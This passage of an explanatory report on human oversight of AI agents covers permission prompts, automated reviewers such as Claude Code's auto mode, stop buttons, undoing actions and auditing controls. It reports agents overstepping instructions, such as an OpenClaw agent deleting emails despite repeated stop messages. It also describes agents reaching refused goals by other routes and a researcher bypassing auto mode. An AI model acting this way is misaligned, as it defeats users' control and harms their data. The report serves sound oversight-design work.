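The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a set of code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer could likewise mistake "arrange my trip" for permission to cancel a meeting. The traveller can reduce this risk by adding "don't change my calendar", because the reviewer reads her messages.

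Anthropic acknowledges that someone who carefully reviews every action before approving it may be less safe with auto mode. Its experiment suggests that few people stay that careful for long.

### What independent tests found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the request left the target, extent or risk of an action unclear. It assessed the 253 actions in which the agent changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With a detection rate of 19%, a check in the $2 example would be worth $0.38 instead of $1.78.

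Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the actions never reached the reviewing model because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. For instance, when the usual command for cleaning up old files wasn't available, the agent edited the files that recorded the system's state. Of the 160 actions the model did review, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the others.

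Ji and colleagues note that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. But ordinary people often give ambiguous instructions, as the traveller did on Wednesday. The test also predates the August version of auto mode, so current results may be better.

Sometimes no reviewer could judge an action from its text alone. The effect of the command "make clean", for example, depends on a file in the software project, so it may delete easily rebuilt temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sandbox. A language model then reads a short report of what the command did. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the previous state and gives the agent the reason.

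Of 682 tasks designed to tempt an agent into causing harm, 19.7% ended in harm without any approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. The researchers used another company's model as the reviewer in auto mode, so the comparison is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells. Both systems also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without approval to 44.0% with auto mode and 48.6% with Caper.

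The difference was larger when the harm was hidden in a program that the command started. Across 102 such tasks, harm occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. Wu and colleagues paired each task with a harmless one that used the same command. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks, but 61.8% when its model decided without the report.

Caper's method works only if the sandbox can contain the effects of the actions the program tries. A travel assistant could fill in an order and show its user the final price before paying, but it can't send her colleagues an email as a trial and then take it back.

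Clearer rules also help. Beno tested reviewing models on 2,643 artificial tool calls, first with plain rules and then with examples of what each rule did and didn't cover. For one model, detection rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Detection improved for all 23 models he could compare. Beno works for a company in this business and was reporting on his own test, but he published the data and rules so that others can repeat it. The traveller could likewise add to her "ask" rule that it covers a message to a colleague but not a reply to the train company's booking system.

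Auto mode stopped most deliberate attacks in tests, but Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher later got past it in several small trials.

### What happens when users write their own rules

Programmers may not be typical of people who will use agents to book trips and answer mail. In August 2026, Yan tested 113 Americans who didn't work in software. The participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

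One group approved every action. In a second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
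| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | About 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

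Broad categories explain some of this. A rule that forbids all spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. But every action that read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach there. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They didn't know what would happen that day, so wanting to decide case by case was understandable.

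It is less clear why they then approved so much. They approved the $25 lounge pass in 61% of prompts, compared with 32% in the group that had to approve each action. Writing rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons. They also approved 24 of 56 prompts for actions that, before the day began, they had said the assistant should never take by itself.

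After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the gap between writing rules and approving each action was still statistically significant, but the gap between writing rules and automated review no longer was. Yan assigned the later recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the randomisation, though the result was similar among the first 94 participants. The purchases were simulated and cost participants nothing. All three groups felt about equally in control, even though they blocked different amounts of overreach.

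Yan's result is consistent with Anthropic's, although automated review did slightly worse than requiring approval for each action. Yan's automated reviewer never blocked anything. It sent all seven overreach actions to the participant, who approved nearly half. Blocking every action it sent to the participant would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport.

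The participants also caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. They read descriptions in ordinary language, such as "Read your private messages", instead of computer commands. In addition, 7 in 18 actions overreached, so the participants had more reason to stay alert than the user of a reliable assistant would. Nobody saw more than 18 prompts, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have tired after 50.

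Yan suggests showing users examples of what an "ask" rule will send back to them. An assistant could also turn repeated approvals into a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as permission to write to one colleague. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

### How software practitioners say they decide

Programmers who use agents at work know that their attention to permission prompts varies. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about these prompts. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose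 of working faster.

The participants reported their own behaviour, and the researchers recruited many of them through professional contacts and social media. The share who read carefully is probably lower than reported.

Three quarters of practitioners say they look more closely at a prompt when an agent wants to change or delete something or gain wider access, and 63.6% say they do so when a request is unexpected. This supports asking about fewer, riskier actions. But Anthropic's testers missed most commands that were both dangerous and out of place, so people may notice fewer such requests than they think.

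Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what a user wants, since she may be tired or in a hurry. Yan's idea of turning approvals into rules is therefore safe only if the user must confirm each new rule, preferably not in the middle of a task.

A refusal can be unclear too. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his decision. A prompt could let users choose between "not this action" and "don't try to achieve this at all". If the traveller refuses to let her assistant cancel a meeting, she probably doesn't want it to ask the organiser to cancel it either.

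### Is automated review too opaque?

The practitioners share part of Michael and Roesner's concern that users can barely see or influence automated decisions. When asked what they would change, 57.9% wanted lasting records of what the agent had done, and 56.1% wanted more precise control over its permissions.

The complaint about control is now fairly weak for Claude Code. Users can leave auto mode with a keyboard shortcut or a menu, and administrators can disable it for everyone in their organisation. Users can also keep manual approval as their default. They can list the reviewer's default rules and add their own, including rules that always block certain actions. But users can't choose to switch the reviewer off unless they know it exists, and many people never change a default.

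The complaint about opacity is harder to answer. The reviewer gives a reason when it blocks an action, but usually allows one with a single word and no explanation. A detailed log could therefore show the user what the agent did, but not why the reviewer allowed it.

Manual approval has a similar weakness, since a click on "allow" doesn't record a reason either, though the user can at least try to remember hers. Where a decision may need explaining later, such as approving a payment from a company account, the reviewer could write a short justification first. This would be slower and cost more, but only for a small share of actions.

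### Choosing who answers

For the airport trip, the traveller can estimate what her own check would be worth. Suppose it costs $0.25 of her time and she catches 60% of harmful actions, about the rate in Yan's study when people had to approve each action.

| Action | Chance of harm | Possible loss | Value of her check | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for trains | 1 in 1,000 | $5 | $0.003 | Nobody needs to |
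| Buy a train ticket within the $40 limit | 1 in 100 | $30 | $0.18 | Code enforces the limit, and an automated reviewer checks the rest |
| Give her passport number to an unfamiliar site | 1 in 50 | $1,000 | $12 | The traveller |
| Write to her colleagues about the meeting | 1 in 4 | $200 | $30 | The traveller |

The probabilities and losses are guesses, but they don't need to be precise. If the chance of harm were ten times higher or lower, only the decision about the ticket would change.

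An automated reviewer should also check the actions she approves, because it costs little and doesn't get tired. It can't replace her review of the message to her colleagues, because it has no information about how much the meeting matters. Questions she can't judge, such as whether to change a web server's security settings, should go to someone who can. If the meeting belongs to a colleague, the assistant should ask for the colleague's approval as well as hers.

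The prompt should describe the effect the user is approving. *Approve What, Exactly?* notes that approval protects the user only against the effects it covers. If a train ticket is bundled with a trial membership, "Buy the 7:40 ticket for $38?" hides the membership. The prompt "Buy the 7:40 ticket for $38 and start a membership that renews at $15 a month?" gives the user a fair chance to refuse.

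## Stopping the program, undoing its actions and taking over

Prompts and reviewers both let some harmful actions through, so an operator must also be able to stop an agent that is already acting. In February 2026, a safety researcher was unable to stop an agent while it was acting.

### The agent that went on deleting emails

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. It had sorted a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then gave it her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It started clearing the inbox anyway.

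The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account and described her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one to bin everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended all its processes by hand, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The agent later reported that it had binned or archived hundreds of emails.

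Yue blamed compaction, the shortening of long conversations, which Codex also does. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and her instruction got lost. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and that it had broken it. That reply is little evidence of the cause, because her question had just restated the rule.

The agent then wrote the rule into a memory file, which survives compaction, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains. This helps, but the rule is still only text that the agent can ignore, like the code freeze at Replit. To make the suggestions Yue wanted, the agent needed permission only to read mail, not to move or delete it.

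Her stop messages probably failed for a different reason, which is that in February the harness passed them to the model as ordinary text. Commenters told her that OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" as a fixed command. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), test version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a run. OpenClaw's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also lists "stop don't do anything", so all three of her messages would work today.

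The list still misses some requests to stop, because a phrase on it has to be the whole message. "Stop deleting my emails", for example, doesn't match. By default, the harness delivers such a message the next time it calls the model. If the agent has just started a command that deletes thousands of emails, they may all be gone by then. Even a message that arrives in time may not help, since in some tests models continued after being told to stop.

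### What a stop has to reach

A stop button for the travel assistant would have to set off these steps, none of which needs the model's cooperation:

1. The harness receives the signal directly and refuses every new tool call.
2. It ends commands that are still running in the background, and any tasks the assistant has delegated to other agents.
3. It clears the steps waiting in line and suspends scheduled tasks, so that nothing starts again without the traveller's consent.
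4. The mail service, the bank and the travel sites stop accepting the assistant's credentials, the passwords or digital keys that give it access.
5. The harness reports what has stopped and what hasn't.

OpenClaw only partly manages the second step. Its help page tells users to end a background process by asking the agent to do it, which is little use if the agent is the problem. OpenClaw handles delegated work better. According to its *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, the "/stop" command also cancels the agents that the main agent has started and clears the session's queue. It then reports how many agents stopped and how many didn't.

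Ending the processes by hand, as Yue did, may not stop a task permanently. When OpenClaw restarts, it automatically resumes delegated tasks that the shutdown interrupted, even if the shutdown was forced, unless they have passed an age limit of at least two hours. This is convenient after a power cut, but a user who has just shut down a runaway agent could restart her computer and find part of the job running again.

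Scheduled tasks can return in the same way. Willison noted that when Anthropic introduced them in Cowork in February 2026, a task that came due while the computer was asleep ran as soon as the computer woke up. Closing the laptop therefore only postponed the task.

An operator can withdraw an agent's credentials without reaching the machine it runs on. Yue might have been able to use her phone to remove the agent's access to her Google account. Withdrawal doesn't always take effect at once, because some services accept a digital key until it expires. The operator also has to withdraw every key, including any that the agent has passed to another program.

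An agent should not be able to disable its own emergency stop. GoClaw's *Panic Stop* describes an agent emergency stop that responds to the word "STOP" on every supported channel, but a single line in the settings turns it off. An agent that can edit its own settings could disable the stop by accident while tidying the file. The operator should also test the stop from the device she will use. The how-to site AllThings.How warns that OpenClaw ignores "/stop" from senders who aren't on its list of approved people.

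### Four ways to halt an agent

| | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The harness holds the next action and keeps the plan | The task, the credentials and any deadlines, such as a hold on a fare |
| Stop | The harness ends the task and drops the remaining steps | The credentials, so the agent can start a new task |
| Revoke permission | A service or the harness rejects a kind of action from now on | The running program, which may look for another way |
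| Shut down | The computer ends the program | The credentials, and perhaps scheduled tasks or copies on other machines |

The traveller should pause the assistant if she needs a minute to think, and stop it if the task was a mistake. She should revoke a permission if she is willing to let the assistant carry on without it and the product allows her to revoke it. When Michael and Roesner tested Cowork, it didn't let users revoke access to folders in old sessions. It makes sense to shut the program down if she no longer trusts it at all.

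The order of these steps also matters. If she revokes the assistant's access to the travel site first, it can't spend any more there, but it also can't cancel a purchase it has just made. If she is losing money or data by the second, she should revoke access first and sort out the purchases herself. Otherwise she should stop new actions, deal with unfinished ones, and then revoke access.

### A safe end state

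A stop command can't interrupt some actions once they have started. tl-elliptec is a program that controls small laboratory motors. According to its documentation, *The stop() command*, a stop command jumps ahead of all waiting commands, but a motor that has already received an order to move to a fixed position will still finish the move. GoClaw also lists network requests already under way among the limits of its emergency stop. Once a payment order has left the harness, the bank will probably carry it out.

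The maker therefore has to decide what state the program should be in after it stops. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to halt in a safe state, but the law can't define that state for every task. Stopping on the spot is sometimes safest and sometimes dangerous. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was after the crash, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway endangers the people behind it.

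Suppose the traveller has asked her assistant to book a flight and a hotel for a conference next month. It has paid $300 for the flight when she presses stop, and it hasn't yet booked the hotel. If everything freezes, she has a flight but nowhere to sleep, and the airline's free cancellation period may run out while nobody acts. If the assistant finishes the job, it spends more of her money after she told it to stop. If it cancels the flight, she may lose a fare she wanted to keep, since she may have objected only to the hotel. A better routine would keep her options open:

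1. The harness sends no new orders.
2. It checks with the airline whether the payment went through, because the stop may have come between the payment and the confirmation. It doesn't send the payment again.
3. It checks with the hotel in the same way and finds no booking, but a room on hold until 6 p.m.
4. It tells her: "Flight paid, $300, free to cancel until midnight. Hotel not booked, room held until 6 p.m. for $150."
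5. She books the room, cancels the flight or does neither. If she doesn't answer by 11:30 p.m., the harness follows whatever default she set beforehand.

Ordinary code should run this routine because the model has stopped. Somebody has to write a separate routine for each kind of booking, so an agent with hundreds of tools will have many actions without one. For those actions, the harness can only freeze and report.

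An assistant can prevent much of the trouble by leaving the step that can't be undone until last. Suppose the $300 flight isn't refundable, the hotel is, and the second booking has a 10% chance of failing. If the assistant buys the flight first, the expected loss is 10% of $300, or $30. If it reserves the hotel first and the flight booking fails, it can cancel the room at no cost.

### What can be undone

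Software can undo changes to data as long as an earlier copy exists. Yue's agent moved many of the emails to the bin or the archive. Gmail normally keeps binned messages for 30 days, so much of the damage was probably reversible. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the agent only as having "attempted" to delete her emails.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete or overwrite it. Restoring a backup can also erase other people's work. If an agent wipes a customer list at 2:50 and the last backup dates from 2:00, restoring the whole list loses the changes everyone else made in those 50 minutes. Restoring only the missing records avoids this, but someone has to identify them first.

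Email programs offer an "undo send" button that works by delaying the message. Gmail holds it for up to 30 seconds, and the sender can cancel it only during that time.

When an action has already affected someone else, the best remedy is often a compensating action, a new step that offsets the old one. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a systematic version for databases. The designer pairs each step of a long job with one that compensates for it, and if the job breaks off, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. For the conference trip, these might be "cancel the hotel" and "refund the flight". Compensation rarely restores the original state exactly. The refund may come minus a fee, and the fare may have risen by the time she wants to book again.

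Disclosure is the hardest action to undo. If an agent reveals a password or card number, its owner can replace it, which makes the old one useless. Matt Robb couldn't replace his address after Muse gave it to a stranger, and the traveller can't take back a message that her colleagues have read. Any check on such actions therefore has to happen before the agent acts.

### How much time a delay buys

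A delay between the assistant's decision and its effect gives the traveller a chance to step in. Suppose she looks at her phone every 30 minutes and needs 2 minutes to read a notice and respond. The chance that she can act in time is then:

**chance = (delay − response time) ÷ time between looks**

With a 10-minute delay, it is (10 − 2) ÷ 30, or about 27%. The table compares two actions from the previous calculations. The message that cancels the meeting has a 1 in 4 chance of doing $200 of harm. The ticket has a 5% chance of being the wrong one, which would cost $30, and its fare rises by $6 an hour. She recognises 60% of the mistakes she sees.

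| Delay | Chance she can step in | Expected saving, message | Expected saving, ticket | Extra fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |
| 10 minutes | 27% | $8 | $0.24 | $1.00 |
| 20 minutes | 60% | $18 | $0.54 | $2.00 |
| 32 minutes | 100% | $30 | $0.90 | $3.20 |

A half-hour delay is well worthwhile for the message, since her colleagues lose little by hearing the news slightly later, but it is never worthwhile for the ticket. A typical "undo send" button allows 30 seconds, which helps only someone who is already watching.

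Delays also add up. If a task has 100 steps that each depend on the one before, and each waits 10 minutes, the task takes almost 17 hours longer. The harness should therefore delay only actions that affect other people or that the user can't reverse, and let the assistant do the rest without waiting.

A limit on speed works better against mass deletion. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026) relays a TechRadar headline from September 2026, which reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a person who stops the agent after five seconds still loses about 2,400 files. If the harness had capped Yue's agent at 10 deletions a minute, she would have lost about 30 emails in the three minutes between her first question and her last order. But with that cap, clearing 5,000 emails she wants to delete would take more than eight hours, so she would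 need a way to raise it for a batch she has checked.

### What the person needs to take over

After a user stops the program, someone usually has to finish the job. That person needs to know what the program has done, what is still pending and why it acted as it did.

The first part should come from the harness's log, with booking references and amounts, because the model's summary may leave something out. The second part, which is easier to forget, includes unfinished orders and promises to other people, such as a message telling the hotel that she will confirm by 6 p.m. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that systems keep a record of outstanding commitments alongside the record of what they are executing. Some products provide part of this. For example, according to Anthropic, Claude Code has a command that lists the current session's tasks.

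The reasons are the least reliable part of the record, since they come from the model. As with the 5:10 train, the traveller should check them against the airline's email before she books anything else. Outsiders may need the record too. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that, after Yue's case, Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California called for an end-to-end audit that reveals what went wrong and who is responsible.

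While she works, the harness should keep the assistant from acting on the same task. Otherwise, both of them may book a hotel.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they signal the driver to resume control. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 people in a simulator of motorway driving at 70 miles per hour. With no deadline, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and those who had been reading were slower and varied more. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

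*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, many of which tested urgent situations. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or doing a task that occupied their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

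These averages are a poor basis for a deadline. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that individual drivers may take much longer, and that the analysis measured how quickly people took over but not how well they drove afterwards. A driver can take over quickly and still drive badly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) reports that drivers who have more time available generally take over later but perform better.

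A driver who has touched the controls may still not have full control of the car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers braked but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. The request to take over may also come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests of two cars in which the systems gave only about half a second's warning when they reached their limits and left the lane.

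The figures in seconds mean little for office software. A driver is already in her seat and can see the road, while the traveller may be in a meeting and has to work out from a log what has happened. Reading a log of 200 entries at 5 seconds each takes about 17 minutes. Some of the patterns probably still apply. Someone absorbed in other work will need longer, practice should help, and a maker should plan for slow responses as well as average ones. A user who presses stop, like a driver who presses the brake, may not yet understand the situation.

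Office software can usually stop and wait for a person, whereas a car at motorway speed has to keep steering until somebody takes over or it comes to a halt. In the simulator described in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, where drivers could lie back and sometimes sleep, the car gave them 30 seconds' warning and then came to a standstill. A travel assistant can stop first and then call the traveller, so it matters much less how quickly she answers. An agent that keeps a hospital's booking system running can't stop and wait, so its operator needs a simple fallback program that takes over at once, and a person on call who has enough time to understand what went wrong.

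## Testing whether the control works

Suppose the traveller's employer wants to buy the travel assistant for all its staff. The seller can demonstrate a stop button, approval prompts and a detailed log, but the employer can't tell from these how often a harmful action gets through. The employer has to test that, as does any auditor or regulator who must approve the system.

### What an overseer needs

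Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that people oversee a system mainly to reduce its risks. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. An auditor can turn each into a question:

| Condition | What it means | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the outcome | If she presses stop now, which actions will still go through? |
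| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and what she can do about it | Can she tell from the prompt that the ticket comes with a membership? |
| Self-control | She can decide what to do and then do it | How many prompts has she already answered today? |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests | Does she lose anything by stopping the agent? |

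The auditor should first press the stop button to see whether it works. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or objections that her workplace routinely ignores. Even when the button works, an overseer with only a split second to override a decision may not reach it in time.

The overseer needs only enough knowledge to achieve her aim. Her self-control can fail through no fault of her own, for instance if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

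Intentions are the hardest condition to check. A recruiter who must both find the best candidates and prevent unfair rejections may neglect the second duty when the two conflict. Accountability can also backfire: if she has to write a report every time she overrules the system, she may let a doubtful decision pass to avoid writing one. An employer could reduce this effect by also asking her to explain a random sample of her approvals. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can't stop someone with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but that satisfying work may make good intentions more likely.

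According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. By this standard, a caseworker who lacked the power or the information to prevent an error was not responsible for it, which is a fairer answer to Ben Green's worry about blame. Sterz and colleagues caution that courts may define responsibility differently.

The conditions are useful for finding out why oversight fails, but they don't measure how well it works. Sterz and colleagues don't say how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the setting. Their argument is conceptual and includes no test data.

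### Five measures

A buyer needs at least five figures, because even a useless control can get a perfect score on any one of them:

| Measure | How a useless control gets a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions stopped | It blocks everything |
| Share of required actions completed | It allows everything |
| Share of harmless actions wrongly stopped | It allows everything |
| Number of prompts | It never asks |
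| The person's total time | She approves without reading |

The tester should count the effects of the assistant's actions rather than the user's clicks. If the user refuses an action and the assistant achieves the same result by another route, the control has failed, even though the log contains the refusal.

Tests need to count wrong stops and completed actions separately, even though the two are related. If a control wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless actions, a task with 20 steps has about a 90% chance of running without a wrong stop. At 5%, the chance is 36%. Some agents find another way after a wrong stop and others give up, so the same rate can leave very different amounts of work unfinished.

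A test should count all the time a person spends on control, including writing rules, reading prompts, restarting the agent and repairing what it did. Paying for this time can be the largest expense. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. He suggests that banks ask which risk each checkpoint is meant to reduce and whether it does so, though he accepts that they may keep some checkpoints for accountability.

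Which of two products is better depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and each wrong stop costs $10. Product A stops 90% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. Product B stops 80% and wrongly stops 0.5%. For every 1,000 actions, this is the expected cost:

| Loss from one harmful action | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 in harm + $500 in wrong stops = $700 | $400 in harm + $50 in wrong stops = $450 |
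| $20,000 | $2,000 in harm + $500 in wrong stops = $2,500 | $4,000 in harm + $50 in wrong stops = $4,050 |

Product B is the better choice for booking trains, and product A is better for running a company's database. If a seller advertised only the share of harmful actions each product stops, A would look better for both tasks.

### Planting harmful actions

Real harmful actions are usually too rare to test with. If 10 actions in 100,000 are harmful, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 3% chance of finding any. Testers therefore plant harmful actions among the ordinary ones, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

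An auditor could test the travel assistant like this:

1. *Choose the actions.* The auditor takes them from the user's "never" rules, from past incidents and from small changes to ordinary actions, such as a ticket for two passengers instead of one. Some should be obvious and others subtle. Each should have a harmless twin that looks similar, so that a reviewer can't succeed by refusing everything unusual.
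2. *Agree on the answers.* Several people independently decide whether each action is harmful. The auditor scores the disputed ones separately instead of dropping them, because unclear cases are often where reviewers make most of their mistakes.
3. *Keep the test blind.* Planted actions appear in the same format as real ones, seldom and at unpredictable times, both early and late in a session. Staff may know that such tests take place, but not when. The seller doesn't see the actions in advance, because it could adjust the product to catch them.
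4. *Prevent real damage.* The harness intercepts every planted action, so approving it has no effect. As a second safeguard, the test uses a copy of the data, mailboxes that belong to the auditor and a payment card with no money on it. Before the test, the auditor approves every planted action to check that nothing happens.
5. *Clean up.* The harness removes the planted actions from the agent's record, so that the agent doesn't plan around a purchase it never made. The auditor tells the overseers which actions were fake, since someone may otherwise believe she has approved a real payment.

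Limits that ordinary code enforces need fewer trials than limits that depend on people or language models. To test a $40 cap in code, the auditor can try to spend $40.00, then $40.01, and then buy two tickets for $30 each. People and language models are less consistent, so the auditor has to test them many times. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends repeating tests with small variations in a realistic environment. It also advises weighing realism against the risk of giving an agent access to real tools too early.

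Planted actions test a control only against the harms the auditor thought of. Some should therefore fall outside the conditions the product was built for. Abbink and colleagues criticised research on shared control for testing only within such conditions. The auditor should also avoid planting too many, because an overseer who meets a harmful action every few minutes will probably stay more alert than she would in a normal week.

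### How many planted actions are enough?

Suppose the assistant's overseers catch 18 of 20 planted actions. That is 90%, but with so few trials they may have been lucky. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such tests. One common method, the Wilson interval, includes every rate *p* that satisfies this condition, where *n* is the number of planted actions:

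**difference between the observed rate and p ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

For a true rate of 70%, the right-hand side is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20), or about 20 percentage points. The observed 90% is 20 points higher, so 70% is only just plausible. The upper limit is about 97%.

| Planted actions caught | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
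| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

At the lower end of the first interval, three in ten harmful actions would get through, and at the upper end, about three in a hundred. If the employer needs a rate of at least 80%, the test with 20 actions can't confirm it, but a test with 100 can. A test with 1,000 is necessary only if a few percentage points matter to the decision. Even a perfect score on 20 actions is possible with a true rate of 84%.

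The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If ten people review 100 planted actions each, one careless person can affect 100 results, so the test provides less information than 1,000 independent trials would. Anthropic avoided this problem by planting one command for each of its 1,053 testers. If the employer has only ten overseers, it should report each person's results separately. The auditor should also use many different actions, because 1,000 copies of the same command test only whether people recognise that command.

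### When almost every alarm is false

A reviewer can have excellent error rates and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent carries out 100,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and an automated reviewer catches 89% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless ones:

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.89 = 8.9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.005 = about 500
- All alarms: about 509

Only about 9 of the 509 alarms, or one in 57, are real. Reading them all would take a person eight and a half hours at a minute each. She would be right 98% of the time if she dismissed every alarm unread, so she gradually learns not to read them.

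This matters most if she can overrule the reviewer. If she recognises 60% of the real alarms, roughly the best rate in Yan's study, the system stops about 5 of the 10 harmful actions. If she recognises 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it stops about one. The seller could still truthfully advertise a reviewer that catches 89% of harmful actions, so the buyer should test the reviewer and the person together, with a realistic number of false alarms.

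The mix of harmful and harmless actions in the seller's test matters just as much. In a test with 100 of each, the same reviewer would raise about 89 real alarms and an average of 0.5 false ones. The seller could claim that 99% of the reviewer's alarms are real, compared with fewer than 2% in the example above. A buyer given such a figure should ask what share of the test actions were harmful.

Reviewing fewer actions can reduce false alarms. Suppose the harness sends only the 2,000 riskiest actions to the reviewer, and these include 9 of the 10 harmful ones. At the same error rates, the reviewer raises about 18 alarms, 8 of them real. The system now misses two harmful actions instead of one, but a person can read 18 alarms carefully. Risky actions are probably also harder to judge, though, which would raise the reviewer's error rates.

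### Feeling in control

Asking users whether they feel in control is easier than planting actions, but both Wired Muscle and Yan's study showed that users' answers are poor evidence of whether the control works. Users can't tell that a stop button is broken until they need it.

People sometimes notice when they lack control. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. Auditors should therefore take complaints of powerlessness seriously, but not treat a lack of complaints as proof of control.

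The auditor can test whether a questionnaire detects a stop button that doesn't work. In a rehearsal, half the overseers get a working button and half get a disconnected one, in a task where few people will need to press it. If both groups report the same sense of control afterwards, the questionnaire can't detect the fault. It may still reveal other problems, such as a prompt that nobody understands.

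### What existing schemes ask for

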